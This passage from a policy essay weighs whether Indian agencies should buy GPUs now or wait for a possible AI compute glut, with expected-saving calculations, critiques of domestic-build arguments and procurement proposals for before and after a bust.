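expected saving = Rs 1,000 crore × (20% + 30% × 40%) = Rs 320 crore

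Only Rs 120 crore of the expected saving comes from the possible glut. The agency would expect to save the other Rs 200 crore even if it were certain that no glut was coming.

| Chance of a glut within the year | Expected saving from waiting | Part due to the glut |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Rs 200 crore | None |
| 10% | Rs 240 crore | Rs 40 crore |
| 30% | Rs 320 crore | Rs 120 crore |
| 50% | Rs 400 crore | Rs 200 crore |
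| 75% | Rs 500 crore | Rs 300 crore |

Suppose a year's use of the GPUs would be worth Rs 400 crore to their users, after running costs, if the GPUs were busy 70% of the time. The agency should then wait only if it thinks the chance of a glut is above 50%. If the GPUs would be busy only 22% of the time, matching the share of the Mission's chips in use, a year's use would be worth about Rs 126 crore, and the agency should wait even if it sees no chance of a glut. With the original 30% chance of a glut, it should wait if it expects utilisation below 56%. The agency can find out far more about its own users than about the timing of a bust, so it should start by estimating how much they would use the GPUs.

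The expected saving also depends heavily on the ordinary 20% fall in GPU prices, which may not happen, since H100 rents rose recently. If prices would rise 10% without a glut, and the 30% chance of a 40-point drop stayed the same, the expected saving would be only Rs 20 crore. The Hindustan Times forecast of a tenfold fall would mean a 90% drop if hardware prices followed. A one-in-ten chance of that drop would add Rs 70 crore to the Rs 200 crore expected from the ordinary fall.

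Waiting has some smaller advantages. The agency could earn interest on its Rs 1,000 crore, perhaps Rs 70 crore at 7%, and its equipment would wear out a year later. But the 30% has to be the chance of a glut, not of a crash in AI shares. If the agency uses the chance of a crash, it will wait too often.

Extending a one-year wait indefinitely would be a mistake. If the chance of a glut stayed at 30% a year, the chance of no glut within three years would be about 34%. By then, an agency with busy users would have given up use worth Rs 1,200 crore, more than the price of the whole purchase.

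The agency can also spend the Rs 1,000 crore in stages. If it has signed-up users for 40% of the GPUs, it can buy those now and put off the rest. Renting compute for the year is another option, as long as the rent is less than the compute is worth to its users.

### The case for building now

Some economists and technologists would object to this plan because buying cheap equipment leaves India dependent on what other countries design. In *How can India produce AI, instead of becoming its tenant?*, Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of the Reserve Bank of India, and the economist Rohit Lamba start with Google's 600-acre site near Visakhapatnam. They write that the site's chips are designed in California and made in Taiwan, and that the models will be Google's. AdaniConneX and Airtel's Nxtra are the infrastructure partners. India provides the land, power, construction and operations, which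 Rajan and Lamba compare to the deal its IT-services boom began with thirty years ago.

Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of Sarvam AI, thinks India now exports data and imports intelligence, as it once exported raw cotton and imported finished cloth, according to Business Today's *India’s ChatGPT obsession is no measure of AI success* (2026). He warns against becoming a digital colony. Sarvam sells Indian models and has received a great deal of subsidised compute, so it would benefit from a policy of building at home, though his argument may still be right.

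Bhandari, writing for the think tank Carnegie India, makes the most practical version of the case. Most of the government's recent papers on AI treat compute as something to procure rather than build or manufacture. Bhandari contrasts the IndiaAI Mission with the India Semiconductor Mission, which used a small team of industry experts and set out to attract chip companies to India. Micron's assembly and test plant in Gujarat and Tata Electronics' packaging plant in Assam are close to commercial-scale production. Tata is also building the country's first large commercial chip factory at Dholera and has signed a preliminary agreement with ASML, the Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto chips. Bhandari wants India to ask what the world needs, not just what India can build on someone else's infrastructure.

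These arguments are strong on skills but weaker on hardware. The Dholera factory will make older types of chip for products such as cars and appliances, so it won't replace Nvidia's GPUs during this boom. Chip plants would also be at risk in a bust. Micron's Gujarat plant handles memory chips, whose prices have risen because of AI, so a collapse in AI orders would hurt its business. Bhandari acknowledges that the infrastructure gap and a scarcity of capital are obstacles for any country trying to build the whole supply chain.

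But a country learns to run large computing clusters, adapt models and build AI services mostly by doing it, so a year without compute delays that learning. The timing example leaves out the value of this experience. If the experience engineers gained in the first year were worth another Rs 100 crore to the agency, a year's use of the busy GPUs would be worth Rs 500 crore, and waiting would be the better choice only if the chance of a glut exceeded 75%.

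India can therefore delay buying some of its hardware while it collects text and speech in Indian languages and trains people to work with them. The data and skills will still be useful after today's GPUs are scrap. The Wire's *The Great AI Gamble* similarly accepts that India needs some compute of its own to avoid complete dependence on foreign platforms, but argues that public support should be selective because many Indians still lack reliable electricity and water.

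### Takshashila's five directions

Arindam Goswami, who wrote *The AI Investment Cycle* for Takshashila, recommends five policies for India:

1. **Favour inference in the IndiaAI Mission.** Goswami would spread inference clusters across Hyderabad, Mumbai and Chennai, which already have fibre and power, and stop trying to compete in training.
2. **Adapt open models.** Public money would pay for tuning them to Indian languages, law, healthcare and farming. The adapted models would remain available whichever American labs survived a crash.
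3. **Set common standards for AI in public services.** These would cover how software connects, what records it keeps, how users move their data and who is liable for automated decisions. Goswami explicitly opposes creating a state-owned AI company.
4. **Write contracts that allow for suppliers failing.** Agencies would be able to take their data away in open formats, large projects would use more than one supplier, and critical services would have an open-source fallback.
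5. **Take part in standards bodies and open-source governance.** India could influence the rules there without spending much capital. Goswami also sees co-operation with the United States on technology as a way to secure access to chips.

The fourth option is the most useful preparation for a bust, because it costs little and doesn't depend on predicting which companies will fail. The first two suit a glut of ageing GPUs, and would help even without a bust. Redirecting the Mission towards inference partly means changing rules such as the seven-day lease, because many of its GPUs can handle both training and inference.

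Goswami's paper is less convincing about India's risks. It says India is not exposed to the financial losses of a sharp correction because its AI investment is almost entirely in applications, but Indian companies are also building data centres with Indian loans. A planner who accepted the paper's assumption might prepare to buy other people's failed data centres and neglect the losses India could face if its own projects failed.

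### Preparing before a bust

A planner needs signals that separate cheap compute from general financial trouble. The thresholds here are suggestions.

| Signal | What it suggests | Response |
|---|---|---|
| One-year rents for the newest GPUs stay below full cost for three months, about $4 an hour for a B200 | A glut | Start renting in stages |
| Lenders sell working GPUs less than two years old in bulk | Forced sales | Test the machines and bid |
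| Cloud companies lack cash and lenders demand more interest | A credit squeeze, which could cause a shortage first | Tighten Indian lending, but don't count on cheap compute |
| US states block projects that companies can still pay for | Displaced demand | Offer the prepared sites |

The credit squeeze is the nearest of these. Croucher reports that, according to the European Central Bank, free cash flow turned negative this year for most American hyperscalers. On its own, that gives Indian banks a reason to check their borrowers, but doesn't yet give Indian users a reason to expect cheaper GPUs.

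Ordinary government purchasing is too slow for a forced sale. India's procurement rules normally give bidders at least three weeks to respond, or four if the buyer wants foreign bids, and approvals add more time. The government could run the competition in advance and sign framework contracts with several suppliers, which would set the terms without committing it to buy anything. For used servers, it could publish a list of acceptable models and a standard test, so that customs officers, the environment ministry and importers all use the same document.

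India would also need to arrange the funding in advance. Ministries generally lose budget funds that they haven't spent by March 31, which pushes them to buy before then whatever the price. A fund that can carry money over would let the government wait for lower prices. Parliament could set the fund's limits beforehand, including a maximum price per useful GPU-hour and a rule that Indian users must have signed up for at least half of the hours. The government could use the measures of readiness described earlier (utilisation, waiting time and paying users) to judge whether those users were likely to use the hours they signed up for.

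Until a glut appears, short contracts are worth paying a little extra for. Suppose an agency rents 1,000 H100s for three years at $2.75 an hour each, and the market rent falls to $1.20 after the first year. Over the remaining two years, the agency would pay about $27 million more than the market rate. A contract it could leave after a year would avoid this, provided it could move its software and data to another supplier.

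### During and after the glut

Once rents have fallen a long way, Indian companies should want longer contracts, because they often promise their own customers a fixed price. A contract of one or two years with a financially strong provider, including a right to renew at a capped price, would be reasonable. Prepaying a weak provider for three years to get a big discount would be a poor bargain. Buyers of used chips can be similarly cautious by starting with a small batch and ordering more once its capacity is fully used.

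The government would also have to decide who gets the cheap compute. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *Lessons for India from the Nvidia saga, and the AI race* (2026) argues that the state should create common foundations for private companies to build on. Its example is UPI, India's shared system for instant payments, on which banks and technology companies compete to offer services. For compute, the common foundation could be a single marketplace where any Indian company can see available GPUs and their prices and rent them the same day.

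The comparison with UPI is limited because one more payment costs the system almost nothing, whereas a GPU that one company is using isn't available to another. If the government made the GPUs nearly free, it would have to bring back committees and queues to allocate them. It would do better to charge most companies the low market price and give researchers and public services a fixed budget to spend in the same marketplace. The government would then also learn which users valued the compute enough to pay for it.

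After the glut, rents would rise again and some users would leave. The government should let them leave before it considers new subsidies, because otherwise it would be paying to preserve services that were viable only at distressed prices. Owners of used chips would have to check every few months whether the chips still earned more than they cost in electricity and space. When they no longer did, the owners could recycle them and keep the buildings and grid connections for newer equipment, bought at the going price.
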